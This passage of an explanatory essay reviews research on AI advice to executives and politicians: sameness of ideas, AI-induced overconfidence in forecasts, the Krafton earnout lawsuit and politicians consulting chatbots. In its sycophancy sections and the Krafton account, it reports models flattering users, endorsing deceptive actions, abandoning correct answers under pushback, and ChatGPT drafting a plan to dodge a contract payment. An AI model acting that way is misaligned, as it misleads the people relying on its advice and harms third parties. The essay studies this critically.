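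*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang et al., 2025) argued that language models repeat themselves and one another. When 25 models were each asked 50 times for a metaphor involving time, their answers fell into just two main groups, which described time as a river or a weaver. One model's answers to the same request typically had a similarity above 0.8.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, showed that a similarity score of 0.8 is less striking than it looks. Jiang and colleagues had compared it with the score for answers to unrelated requests, which is about 0.11. But two answers to the same request score about 0.7 even when they express different ideas, because they share a subject and a style. Part of the effect remained under this stricter comparison. Pairs of answers to the same request exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often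 as pairs with different ideas.

Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 metaphors for time from 15 newer models, and 80.5% of them included a river. Three drawn at random would all include a river about half the time. The rest contained dozens of rarer comparisons, such as a pickpocket or a glacier, so the models could produce other ideas but seldom did.

People might also say "river", but neither study compared the models with people. Schaeffer and colleagues collected some human answers in a pilot but left them out because they suspected that AI had written most of them. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) compared 23 models with people in 13 languages and found human answers more varied in every language. Switching to another model brings more variety than asking the same one again, since answers from different models had an average similarity of 0.750, compared with 0.857 for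 repeated answers from one model.

Product ideas, which are closer to business strategy, show a similar pattern. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) found that GPT-4's ideas for products aimed at college students were significantly more alike than people's ideas. On a map of 35 squares that placed similar ideas together, the human ideas fell in 20 squares and the AI ideas in 16.

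### Sameness in strategic advice

There are fewer direct tests of strategic advice, and their results conflict. Fortune (2026) describes a study led by Esade Business School in which several language models, asked about a workplace problem, favoured advice that matched current buzzwords over advice that suited the situation, a tendency the researchers called "trendslop". *Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (2026) cites two other tests in which leading models wrote coherent business strategies but struggled to set a company apart from its rivals.

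*A Detailed Study on LLM Biases Concerning Corporate Social Responsibility* (2025) found that companies using different models may get fundamentally different advice about whose interests to put first. Descriptions of a company's culture also changed the answers substantially. The advice therefore varies between companies, but a model that adapts to a company's culture may just repeat the views its managers already hold.

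Similar advice is not a problem when the facts support only one good answer. If every chatbot tells a chain with no cash to postpone a new shop, they may all be right. Similar advice is more worrying when the right answer depends on facts the adviser lacks, as with the Kenyan stalls, because the adviser can then only repeat common advice.

Otis and colleagues recruited owners from all over Kenya, so few of them competed with each other. The researchers warn that if most businesses had an AI adviser, their methods could become more alike, and the resulting price competition could lower everyone's profits.

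### Asking for variety

Rephrasing a request makes the answers only slightly more varied. Jiang and colleagues had 42 models answer 30 requests and several paraphrases of each. Answers to the same wording had an average similarity of 0.821, compared with 0.781 for answers to different wordings of the same request.

Asking a model for something unusual works better, but only to a degree. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five such requests, including one to avoid the metaphor that most models would choose. The most effective request reduced the most common idea's share of classifiable answers from 48% to about 35%. But the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly, and about twice as many answers were too vague or mixed to classify. The researchers did not test the quality of the answers.

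*Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion from about 1.1 million poems by 16 models. The models could write varied poems but by default did not, and they came close to human variety when the request was rare. An owner might therefore get more from asking "How can a stall with no fridge earn money between two and five in the afternoon?" than "How can I get more customers?"

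Asking for many options in one request also seems to increase variety. In the time experiment, 26 of the 37 comparisons appeared only in answers that offered several metaphors at once, although most of these answers came from only five of the models. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that a more elaborate prompting method for increasing variety did no better than asking for all the answers together. Showing the model examples can reduce variety, since GPT-4's product ideas became slightly more alike when its instructions included some.

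*A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) gives two reasons for the sameness. A model blends everyone's knowledge, whereas each person knows only a part and so starts from a different place. Models also fixate on their early ideas, as people do. If this is correct, a user should start a new conversation for each set of options and provide different facts in each conversation, such as regular customers' complaints in one and the supplier's price list in another.

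More options are easy to get. In *More Ideas, Less Strategic Focus*, a trial with 305 MBA students, help from a language model increased the number of alternatives they produced. But more varied options increase both the possible gain and the possible loss. If the five suggestions in the earlier example had ranged from −30% to +30%, the owner who could spot the bad ones would have gained 13.3% instead of 6.7%, and the owner drawn to the worst one would have lost 30% instead of 15%. An owner who is unsure of their own judgement should test an unusual suggestion before applying it to the whole business, as the food-stall owner did with the special meals.

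## Executives forecasting and investing with AI information

The Kenyan owners mostly asked their adviser for things to try. Executives also ask AI systems for forecasts, because the value of a new shop or a merger depends on future sales, costs and share prices. A forecast can do harm if it makes executives more confident without making them more accurate, and an experiment with ChatGPT suggests this sometimes happens.

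### Forecasting Nvidia's share price

The Harvard Business Review article *Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders, 2025) describes an experiment in which about 300 managers and executives forecast the share price of the chip maker Nvidia. According to *AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025), participants saw a chart of the recent price and privately forecast the price one month ahead. The researchers then randomly assigned them either to discuss the share in small groups without AI or to consult ChatGPT without talking to anyone. Everyone then made a second forecast.

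Both groups started with similar expectations. The ChatGPT users then raised their forecasts by an average of $5.11, while the discussion group lowered theirs by $2.20. A month later, the second forecasts proved less accurate than the first for the ChatGPT users and more accurate for the discussion group.

The researchers inferred confidence from how many forecasts included decimals, reasoning that someone who predicts $141.37 instead of $140 is claiming too much precision. Executives made such forecasts more often after consulting ChatGPT and less often after a discussion. But they may simply have copied a figure ChatGPT gave them. Asking for a range would have been a better test, because overconfident people give ranges that are too narrow.

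The accuracy result is also weaker than a sample of 300 suggests, because everyone who forecasts the same share for the same day is right or wrong about one price. Suppose both groups had first expected an average of $140:

| Price after a month | Error of the average first forecast | After ChatGPT | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $130 | $10.00 | $15.11 | $7.80 |
| $150 | $10.00 | $4.89 | $12.20 |

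If Nvidia's stock had done well that month, ChatGPT would have looked like the better adviser, even with the same people and conversations. The rise in optimism doesn't depend on how the stock performed, so it is the more reliable finding.

### Why the ChatGPT users became more optimistic

Parra-Moyano and colleagues offer five explanations. ChatGPT may have extrapolated from Nvidia's past rise. Executives may have given its detailed, confident answers more weight than the answers deserved, and having such a powerful tool may have made them feel that they knew everything. ChatGPT also lacks the fear that a steep price rise can cause in people. The people in the discussion groups heard other views and did not want to look naive.

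The first explanation has independent support. Chen, Green and colleagues (2025), in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, found that language models forecast that trends in share prices will continue, although individual shares' returns tend to reverse. The forecasts were also too optimistic, and their ranges were too narrow. People make the same mistake with trends, so an executive who already expects a rise may get a second opinion with the same bias.

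The experiment can't separate the other explanations, because one group worked alone with ChatGPT while the other held discussions without it. The discussion group may have improved simply because its members moved towards each other's forecasts, which cancels out some individual errors. The researchers sensibly recommend getting a first assessment from AI and then debating it with colleagues, but neither group tried this.

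ChatGPT had no live market data in this experiment. In *Large Language Models and Stock Investing*, Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk (2026) tested four newer chatbots and still found outdated or invented information and misunderstandings about finance in their answers. With guidance and supervision, however, the chatbots were able to beat the market.

Executives in the Nvidia experiment also made their second forecast before they could see ChatGPT make a mistake. Executives who use an AI system every month may react differently. *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* (McKinley, Brau and colleagues, 2026) reports that managers respond more strongly to an error from an AI system than to one from an equally good traditional model. An executive might therefore trust an AI system's forecasts too much at first and too little after one month's forecast is wrong.

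### The same advice and different investments

The ChatGPT users could ask whatever they liked, so they didn't all receive the same information. For *The Human Factor in AI-Based Decision-Making* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2021), Philip Meissner and Christoph Keding gave 140 senior executives in the United States the same advice. The executives imagined deciding whether to invest in a technology that could open up new business, and read that an AI system had recommended the investment. The executives then said how likely they were to invest, how much money they would commit and how much input they wanted from the AI.

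The researchers compared executives with four decision styles. Rational decision-makers analyse problems step by step, intuitive-spontaneous ones act quickly on feeling, dependent ones look for support from others, and avoidant ones put decisions off. Some executives invested up to 18% more than others after receiving identical advice.

Rational executives were reluctant to give up control, while avoidant ones were happy to let the AI decide. Meissner and Keding call those who reject the advice "skeptics", those who weigh it against their own view "interactors", and those who hand over the decision "delegators". Skeptics may overrate their own judgment, and delegators may count on the recommendation to protect them from blame and then take risks that the company would not want.

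Since the technology was imaginary, nobody can say whether the larger or the smaller investment was better. The typical gap was also smaller than 18%, which was the largest, and part of that gap may be unrelated to AI, because people who act on feeling may invest more whoever advises them. Even so, a company is unlikely to want the size of an investment to depend on which executive read the report.

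Keding and Meissner (2021) studied research and development spending in a related experiment with 150 senior executives (*Managerial overreliance on AI-augmented decision-making processes*). They conclude that AI advice changes executives' choices and distorts how they see the likely results. Advice that makes a decision feel better founded can therefore lead executives to invest more even if the forecast behind it is no better.

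### How confidence outruns accuracy

Psychologists noticed this gap between feeling informed and being right long before chatbots existed. Slovic (1973) described the classic experiment in *Behavioral problems of adhering to a decision policy*, a talk to investment researchers. Eight expert horse-racing handicappers, who assess horses' chances, received a list of 88 facts about past performance. Each chose the five facts he most wanted, then the top 10, 20 and 40, and predicted races with each amount.

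On average, the handicappers were as accurate with five facts as with 40. Three got worse as they received more facts, two improved, and three stayed about the same. All eight became more confident. Slovic also had them judge the same races twice, and they contradicted themselves more often when they had more facts.

The study's design partly explains why accuracy stayed flat. The handicappers had picked their most useful facts first, so the later ones added less. Facts about the same horse also overlap. If all the facts were equally good clues and their errors had a correlation of 0.5, the formula for correlated forecasts would make five facts worth 1.7 independent clues and 40 facts worth only 2.0. Going from five facts to 40 would then reduce the typical error by about 8%, but someone who treated the facts as independent would expect a reduction of 65%.

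Eight people are a small sample, but later work supports the result. In *Effects of amount of information on judgment accuracy and confidence*, Tsai, Klayman and Hastie found in three studies that people's confidence rose more than their accuracy as they received more information. The researchers think people fail to allow for their own limited ability to use the extra information.

The effect is not universal. In *Effects of amount of information on predictions of uncertain quantities*, participants gave ranges meant to contain the true figure 90% of the time. Their ranges were too narrow, but extra information made them wider and the predictions more accurate, so overconfidence fell. Stating a range may have helped, since it makes people think about how wrong they could be.

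### Richer reports and worse forecasts

The closest modern parallel to the horse-racing result comes from financial analysts. In December 2023 the data company FactSet added to its platform an AI system that answers questions, finds data and draws charts. *Generative AI for Analysts* (Xue, Zhang and Zhu, 2025) compared how analysts' reports that cited FactSet changed after this with how other reports changed over the same period. The sample was 46,853 pairings of a report with a company it covered.

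The FactSet reports began using 26% more sources, covering 24% more topics and applying 21% more methods of analysis. More of them appeared within three days of a company's results. But their earnings forecasts became less accurate relative to the others by 0.157 standard deviations, and investors traded less in response to them.

Forecast accuracy fell mainly among analysts who followed many companies, worked in small teams or revised several forecasts on the same day. Analysts with more time lost little or no accuracy. Xue and colleagues also gave the signals in the reports to a forecasting program, whose accuracy did not fall. The new information was therefore probably sound, and busy analysts had trouble combining it, especially when it conflicted. The researchers could see only whether a report cited FactSet, not whether the analyst had used the AI, and analysts chose their own data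 supplier.

Unlike that study, the randomised experiment in *Beyond Black Boxes* measured confidence. In December 2024, each of 976 managers wrote a plan for a profitable start-up that would halve restaurants' food waste within five years. They then revised their plans alone, with the general-purpose model GPT-4o, or with three AI agents that led them through the reasoning behind their plans. Two experts rated every version without knowing who had received help.

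| | GPT-4o | Three AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Manager's own estimate of success | +1.7 points | +3.3 points |
| Experts' estimate of success | +6.2 points | No clear change |
| Experts' rating of quality, from 1 to 5 | +0.26 | No clear change |

The figures are changes beyond those of managers who worked alone. GPT-4o users became a little more confident, and the experts thought the increase was justified. The AI agents raised managers' confidence more but did not improve the average plan. They did improve experienced managers' plans, without inflating those managers' confidence. The most highly educated participants became more confident, but their plans did not improve.

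Managers who worked alone also raised their estimate of success by about 5 points after going over their own plan again. Some of the reassurance people get from a chatbot may therefore come from spending more time on an idea they already like.

### When AI information improved forecasts

Other experiments found large benefits. In *AI-augmented predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2025), 991 people answered six forecasting questions with the help of a language model. Those with a stronger model were 24% to 28% more accurate than those with a weaker one that gave no numerical predictions. One of the stronger models was designed to be overconfident and to ignore how often similar events had happened in the past, yet it still improved accuracy.

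The study used only six questions, and one of them distorted the results. Without that question, the careful assistant improved accuracy by 41% and the overconfident one by 29%. The study also doesn't describe its participants as managers. But six outcomes are a better test than one share price, and these assistants gave explicit forecasts that participants could discuss with them.

AI forecasts have improved since those experiments. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that matched superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, on a standard test. By late 2026, according to *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026), AI was forecasting geopolitical events better than humans. The ChatGPT model in the Nvidia experiment is therefore a poor guide to how accurate an executive's AI adviser would be today.

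AI has also beaten managers at a task closer to business strategy. Felipe Csaszar and colleagues asked AI models and 346 managers to compare 30 new crowdfunding projects and predict which would raise more money (Smelser, 2026, *AI outperformed humans in a prediction tournament featuring technology ventures*). The projects began after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have known the results. The best people picked the winner in three out of five comparisons, and the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, in nearly four out of five.

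Combining the managers' judgments with the AI's made the predictions less accurate than the AI's alone. A person who is less accurate than an AI can still improve its forecast, but only up to a point. If the person's errors and the AI's have a correlation of 0.2, a simple average of their forecasts beats the AI's alone only when the person's typical error is less than about one and a half times the AI's. An executive with larger errors than that should use the AI's forecast unchanged. The forecast only estimates how much money a project will raise, so the executive still has to decide what to do about it.

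Better information can also improve people's sense of what they know. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), beginners with language models became more confident, but their confidence also predicted their scores better. When they felt completely certain, they scored about 45%, compared with 35% for beginners without the models, so they were still badly overconfident, but less so than the other group.

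### Telling useful information from reassurance

A changed choice is the easiest sign of useful information to look for, but it is not enough, because the ChatGPT users changed their Nvidia forecasts and did worse. Useful information leads people to change only the choices that need changing. In the law-school test that Cohen and colleagues used, students who read the AI's explanations answered correctly 89% of the time when the AI was right and 48% of the time when it was wrong. If the explanations had merely reassured them, they would have followed the AI in both cases.

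Calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy, shows whether a person has learned anything even when the choice stays the same. One way to score it is to take the probability someone gave to an event, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it did not, and square the result. A lower average is better. Suppose the head of the furniture chain predicts whether new shops will succeed:

| | Stated confidence | How often right | Average score |
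|---|---|---|---|
| Before the AI report | 70% | 70% | 0.21 |
| After a report that only reassures | 85% | 70% | 0.23 |
| After a useful report | 80% | 80% | 0.16 |

In the earlier example, counting one survey twice reassured the head of the chain enough to open a shop that would lose 2 million euros on average.

Better results are the most convincing evidence that AI information helps, but detecting an improvement takes many decisions. To show reliably that the information raises the share of correct decisions from 60% to 70%, a company would need about 350 decisions made with it and 350 made without it. No board makes that many large decisions, but a chain with forty shops makes 480 monthly sales forecasts a year, although a national slump would make many of them wrong at once. The chain could give managers the AI's information for a random half of the forecasts and ask for a range as well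 as a single figure in every forecast.

Before making a single large decision, an executive can at least check their own understanding. In *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026), 85 people used different versions of an AI learning tool. The version built around explanations for one's future self took the most effort, but people judged their own understanding most accurately when they used it.

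## Krafton's chief executive and ChatGPT

Unlike the executives who forecast Nvidia's share price, Changhan Kim, chief executive of the South Korean games company Krafton, had a strong reason to want a particular answer when he consulted ChatGPT in June 2025. Krafton was likely to owe almost $200 million under a contract he had come to regret, and he wanted a way out. Some of ChatGPT's answers later came out in a lawsuit, so outsiders can compare the advice with what the company did next. The Delaware judge Lori Will (2026) set out the facts and ruled against Krafton in *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc*.

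### The contract and the in-house warning

In October 2021 Krafton bought Unknown Worlds, the American studio that makes the underwater survival game Subnautica. It paid $500 million upfront and promised up to $250 million more depending on the studio's revenue, an arrangement called an earnout. Krafton would owe $3.12 for each dollar of revenue above $69.8 million in the studio's best four consecutive quarters, until the payment reached its cap at revenue of about $150 million. Within that range, each extra dollar of sales would cost Krafton at least $2.12 more than it brought in.

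Such a buyer can gain by delaying a popular game until the earnout period ends. Here, the period ran until the end of 2025, or June 2026 if the sellers chose to extend it. To guard against such a delay, the contract left the founders, Charlie Cleveland and Max McGuire, and the studio's head, Ted Gill, in control of the studio's operations, including release dates, as long as at least one of them worked there. Krafton could dismiss them only for serious misconduct, such as a felony or intentional dishonesty.

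In May 2025 Krafton's finance team forecast that an August release of Subnautica 2 would trigger a payment of about $192 million, more than twice what Krafton thought the studio was worth. The release would be in "early access", meaning that players buy an unfinished game and help to improve it. Kim feared that paying would make him look like a "pushover", and began to consider dismissing all three leaders. On 2 June Maria Park, Krafton's head of corporate development, warned him that dismissing them would expose the company to a lawsuit and harm its reputation, and that it would probably still owe the money if the game met its sales goal.

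### What Kim asked and what ChatGPT answered

Kim also asked ChatGPT about the matter, then complained to Park that it "starts to answer that it is difficult to cancel the earn-out." This was much the same as Park's own view. It is the earliest answer on record, but "starts to" suggests that Kim may have received more encouraging ones before it. The phrase may also be loose wording, since Kim testified through a translator. Kim deleted the chat, so nobody can check what the earlier answers were, if there were any.

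His next known request was different. He asked what Krafton should do if it could not reach a deal with the studio's leaders, and ChatGPT wrote a "Response Strategy to a 'No-Deal' Scenario". Will also traces the idea of an internal task force to ChatGPT. Kim called it Project X, and its job was either to negotiate a deal on the earnout or to take over the studio. She concludes that Krafton followed most of the chatbot's recommendations over the next month:

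| ChatGPT's suggestion | What Krafton did |
|---|---|
| Form a task force | Set up Project X |
| Present the dispute as a matter of quality and fans' trust | Posted a message on the studio's websites, falsely stating that the founders were considering an invitation to lead the game again |
| Lock down publishing rights and access to the code | Cut off the studio's control of its page on Steam, the main online shop for its games |
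| Prepare legal material, log all communications and seek outside advice | Sent the founders a letter of demands and collected evidence of Cleveland's work on films |

Buyout talks then stalled. On 27 June Richard Yoon, Krafton's head of strategy, wrote that a takeover might be easier, and Kim replied, "Set a date." On 1 July Krafton dismissed all three leaders. The only reason it gave was that they intended to release the game too early.

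Will quotes some of ChatGPT's answers that Kim passed on to colleagues, but none of his prompts. In *A gaming CEO asked ChatGPT how to avoid paying a $250 million*, Gioino (2026) writes that Kim refused to accept the first answer and pushed further. That is plausible, but he may instead have accepted that the payment was hard to cancel and asked how to bargain over it. A caption in the same article says that ChatGPT told the company to oust Gill, but the summary that Will quotes includes no advice to dismiss anyone.

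### What the court found

Fortis Advisors sued Krafton on behalf of the studio's former shareholders. Krafton then stopped using the state of the game to justify the dismissals. It argued instead that the founders had hidden how little they now worked on games, and that all three leaders had copied large amounts of company data.

Will found that Krafton had long known about the founders' reduced roles. The three were wrong to copy the files, but they had done it to protect the studio's work during a takeover, and they returned them. She ruled that neither the reduced roles nor the copying amounted to intentional dishonesty, so Krafton had broken the contract. In March 2026 she reinstated Gill, barred Krafton from obstructing his decision on the release, and extended the earnout deadline by 258 days, to 15 September 2026.

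Will did not assess the quality of ChatGPT's advice or criticise Kim for using AI. Gioino credits her with a remark that executives must exercise independent human judgement, but the opinion does not contain it. The strategy document mattered as evidence of motive. Krafton had to show that it would have dismissed the three for copying data. Will did not believe this, because in June its executives had concentrated on avoiding the payment. The finance forecasts, Park's warning and Kim's messages were also evidence of that motive, so Krafton would probably have lost even if Kim had never used ChatGPT.

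NDTV's *Gaming CEO Uses ChatGPT To Dodge $250 Million Payout. This Happens Next* reproduces a statement to Fortune in which Krafton respectfully disagreed with the ruling. The Korea Times' *Krafton, Unknown Worlds settle legal dispute over bonuses* (2026) reports that the game came out in May 2026 and sold more than 4 million copies, and that the two sides settled and withdrew all their lawsuits at the start of July. Gill left the studio again, according to the headline of Holt's *Messy Subnautica 2 saga ends with Unknown Worlds CEO departing again* (2026). The developers are to receive more than the contract required, according to Parreno's *Subnautica 2 Devs Are Getting Higher Bonuses Than They Were Contractually Obligated* (2026).

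The settlement ended the case before its second phase, in which Will would have decided whether Krafton owed damages for the delay. The strong sales don't show that the game was ready in August 2025, because the developers had nine more months to work on it.

### Chat records as evidence

Before the trial, the plaintiffs complained that Krafton had first refused to hand over the ChatGPT conversations and then confirmed that they no longer existed. Thubron's *Lawsuit claims Krafton boss asked ChatGPT how to dodge $250 million* reports that Krafton called the claim about ChatGPT untrue and a distraction, and accused Cleveland of reminding the other two to delete anything incriminating from their own accounts. GamesRadar+ quotes Kim's later testimony that he had used ChatGPT for faster answers, "just like Google search". He admitted at trial that he had deleted relevant chats, and Hitmarker's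 *Krafton CEO admits to consulting ChatGPT amid Subnautica 2 legal battle* gives privacy concerns as his reason.

Kim deleted the chats, but some of their content still reached the court because he had told Park about one answer and sent the strategy document to Yoon. The surviving record is therefore mainly what he thought was worth sharing. If ChatGPT also warned him that locking the studio out would break the contract, that warning was lost, so it could neither help nor embarrass Krafton.

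Legal privilege lets a client keep confidential discussions with a lawyer about legal advice out of court. In *Earnouts, AI, and Equitable Remedies*, the law firm Sidley states that Kim's chats were not privileged because no lawyer was involved, but Will did not rule on the question. Dhanawade, Favia and Stanger are more cautious in *How a Buyer's AI Conversations Sank Its Earnout Avoidance Strategy*, warning that such chats may not be privileged, that opponents may be able to demand them, and that deleting them can make matters worse.

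When executives commission a report to protect themselves, it usually records only the answer. A chat log also records their questions, which can show what they were hoping to hear.

### Asking until an answer suits

Suppose half of a company's plans are good. An AI adviser approves 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones, and each new answer is independent of the last. The executive keeps asking about a plan until the adviser approves it or patience runs out, and shows the board only the approval:

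| Most times the executive will ask | Bad plans that win approval | Chance that an approved plan is good |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 90% |
| 3 | 27% | 79% |
| 10 | 65% | 61% |

A board that saw the whole log could judge a plan much better, because it would know whether the adviser had rejected the plan before approving it. If the adviser rejected a plan twice and then approved it, the chance that the plan is good is only 10%, since the approval cancels only one of the two rejections.

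Real chatbots tend to repeat themselves, so asking the same question again changes less than the table implies. But users usually reword the question, leave out an awkward fact or complain about the answer, and each of these can make the chatbot more likely to approve.

Asking again is often sensible, as it was for Nutt's most successful buyers and for Obama in 2009. It becomes a problem when the user has learned nothing new and only wants a different answer.

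Kim's case suggests that an executive can get around an unwelcome answer by changing the question instead of repeating it. The answer to "Can we cancel this payment?" may be no, but "What should we do if they won't make a deal?" assumes that the company should try to avoid paying and asks only for a plan. An adviser can answer the second question competently without reconsidering that aim. Executives who want to guard against this can require every set of options to include dropping the aim, with its cost. For Krafton, that option was to let the studio release its game and pay about $192 million. Park had pointed out that dismissing the leaders might well cost as much and also lead to a lawsuit.

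### Whether people prefer a flattering adviser

ChatGPT's answer of 2 June was unwelcome and seems to have been correct, so it was the opposite of sycophantic. The strategy document is harder to classify. ChatGPT did what Kim asked, but Will quotes no passage in which it told him he was right or the plan was lawful. Helping with a bad plan is a different failing from praising one, and researchers have mostly measured praise.

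*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when users described manipulating or deceiving someone. In one of the paper's two experiments, which involved 1,604 people in total, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. Those who used the sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They still rated its answers about 9% higher in quality and were 13% more willing to use it again. The disputes were personal, so the effect may be larger or smaller for a contract that lawyers and colleagues also examine.

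*Sycophantic AI Increases Attitude Extremity and Overconfidence* (2025), by Rathje, Ye and colleagues, reports three experiments in which 3,285 people discussed political topics with chatbots. People enjoyed the chatbots that agreed with them and considered them unbiased, but saw those that disagreed as highly biased. When the researchers separated two parts of sycophancy, they found that validation made the conversation more enjoyable, while one-sided facts made people more extreme and more certain. Asking an AI system for information instead of a recommendation therefore doesn't protect decision-makers if the system selects facts to please them.

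### How training on approval produces sycophancy

Training can turn people's slight preference for agreeable answers into a strong habit in a chatbot. Developers commonly show people two answers to the same question and ask which is better. They train a second program to predict these choices, then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score well with that program. If people choose the agreeable answer in 55% of otherwise equal pairs, that answer gets the higher score every time. A chatbot that learned only to maximise the score would then agree in all such cases.

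*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found such a preference. In its comparison data, people were more likely to choose an answer if it matched the user's views. The study also tested five chatbots. One of them, Claude 1.3, wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions when a user questioned its correct answers.

OpenAI had this problem on a large scale shortly before Kim consulted ChatGPT. In late April 2025, it updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, then withdrew the update within days because the model had become too flattering. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Users in small trials had liked the new version. Some expert testers felt something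 was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy before release and went ahead. Users' approval had outweighed the testers' doubts, much as Drexler feared when he warned about appealing advice. Kim asked about the earnout five weeks after the withdrawal, but Will does not identify the model Kim used.

OpenAI then began to measure sycophancy before releases. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives GPT-4o a sycophancy score of 0.145 and the main GPT-5 model 0.052, where lower is better. In early measurements of real use, sycophancy fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users. Many users objected to losing GPT-4o, and OpenAI quickly restored it for paying customers, then retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026. The users who objected may have missed its warmth more than its flattery, but a company that depends on subscriptions has to take such complaints seriously.

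In *Protecting the well-being of our users* (2025), Anthropic tested a harder situation by having newer models continue real conversations in which older Claude models had sometimes been sycophantic. Claude Opus 4.5 changed course appropriately only 10% of the time, and the smaller Haiku 4.5 did so 37% of the time. Developers have since replaced these models, but the result suggests that an executive who has spent an hour developing a plan with a chatbot should ask for a verdict in a new conversation, preferably without revealing whose plan it is.

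### Whether a compliant human would have done the same

Much of the evidence suggests that Kim might have acted the same way with a willing human adviser. He was considering dismissals before the first ChatGPT answer on record. PC Gamer reports that he testified to also consulting the legal, finance, corporate and public relations teams, so Gioino's claim that he bypassed his lawyers is wrong or at least exaggerated. Park herself sent him the clause under which the leaders kept control as long as any one of them remained. Yoon circulated a draft announcement addressed to fans on 4 June, around the time ChatGPT was suggesting a public campaign, so some of the steps that match the chatbot's advice may have been Yoon's idea. Yoon also proposed going ahead with the takeover.

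Other colleagues resisted. Park told Kim that the game was not in such bad shape, and Krafton's creative director favoured releasing it that year. Another employee suspected that people were inventing excuses not to pay. Without ChatGPT, Kim would have needed someone willing to turn his wish into a plan. ChatGPT did this without the reluctance several of his staff showed. A human strategist might have hesitated for fear of having to testify, although Yoon evidently did not.

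The dismissals would probably have happened anyway. ChatGPT more likely affected how quickly Krafton acted and which steps it took first, such as locking the studio out of Steam, though a single case can't establish even that. Cheng and colleagues' experiments are better evidence of what flattering advice does in general, because participants were randomly assigned an adviser and those given the flattering one became surer of themselves. An executive less determined than Kim, with no one like Yoon on staff, could get the same encouragement from a chatbot.

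## Heads of government and legislators who consult chatbots

Kim's exchanges with ChatGPT became public because Krafton's opponents sued. Politicians' use of chatbots has usually become public without a lawsuit. A Swedish prime minister mentioned using them in an interview, a journalist obtained a British minister's chatbot queries under freedom of information law, and a South Korean president published a chatbot's answer himself.

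### Kristersson's second opinion

In August 2025 Swedish prime minister Ulf Kristersson told the newspaper Dagens Industri that he often consulted AI for a second opinion. Thanh Danh (2025), in *AI in government?*, quotes his typical questions: "What have others done? And should we think the complete opposite?" He was asking for information and for an alternative to the current plan, which is much the same as what Obama wanted from his generals in 2009.

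Asking the second question is a good habit, but a chatbot can write a persuasive case against almost any policy, so receiving one is little evidence that the policy is wrong. Kristersson would learn more by also asking for the best case in favour and comparing the two.

Critics replied that Swedes had elected Kristersson, not ChatGPT. According to tv3.lt, experts also worried about false answers and about sensitive material reaching American servers. Kristersson's press secretary said that no sensitive information went into the tool and that it served as a sounding board. That answers the worry about secrecy but not accuracy. Tavares (2025) objects in *When Politicians Mistake AI Hype for Strategy* that consumer chatbots can't verify their answers, and wants governments to use purpose-built tools that keep records for auditors. Kristersson described his questions only in general terms, so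 outsiders can't judge the answers he received.

### Kyle's released queries

Better records exist for Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary. In January 2025 someone requested his whole ChatGPT history. DSIT's *Export of Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history* (2025) explains that his department refused because the account mixed personal and official use, and separating the two would cost more than the legal limit of £600. The department suggested a narrower request and released his official queries in March.

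Kyle asked ChatGPT for definitions of terms such as "quantum" and for podcasts that would reach a wide audience, according to The Independent's *Tech secretary asks ChatGPT for policy advice*. He also asked why small and medium-sized British businesses were so slow to adopt AI. *Technology secretary turns to AI for advice, FOI reveals* (Villegas, 2025) reports that ChatGPT answered with a list of ten barriers.

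These were requests for information, except the one about podcasts, which asked for a set of options. Kyle has called ChatGPT "a very good tutor", according to Eastern Eye, and his department defended it as a way to save labour. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) called the question about small businesses a poorly considered prompt. One problem is that the question assumes that adoption is slow, and a chatbot can list ten plausible barriers whether or not British firms are behind.

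### Lee's answer from Gemini

South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, publicly cited a chatbot in a dispute over who should attend cabinet meetings. On 20 October 2026, the head of a new agency that investigates serious crimes attended one. Opposition politicians objected that the agency might have to investigate the people in the room. The next day, Lee posted a text headed "I asked Gemini", which said that excluding the agency's head would contradict the law placing the agency under the president.

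Lee was seeking support for a view he already held. The Korea Times' *Why Gemini is at the center of Korean politics* (2026) reports that he had called for such attendance since January. Lee wrote that he had cited Gemini to show how far the criticism departed from basic logic and facts, not because he lacked the answer. His office said he had only checked the law and had not asked an AI how to govern.

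Opponents then asked Gemini too and published answers that supported their position. One asked whether attendance could damage confidence in the agency's neutrality, and Gemini answered that it could. Na Kyung-won, an opposition lawmaker, accused Lee of getting "a biased answer through a biased question." Another lawmaker said that Gemini gives people the answer they want if they press it, according to Segye Ilbo. A party spokesman argued that a president should get legal interpretations from the Constitutional Court or the government's legislation ministry, Bae reports.

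Lee's post, which HK01 reproduces, contains Gemini's answer but not his question, so nobody can check Na's charge. The answer quotes the constitution and the relevant statutes, but it also goes beyond legal facts by calling the opposing argument sophistry. A president can have the legal power to invite an investigator to cabinet and still weaken public trust by doing so, which resolves much of the apparent contradiction. The agency's head attended cabinet again on 27 October.

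### Members of the US Congress

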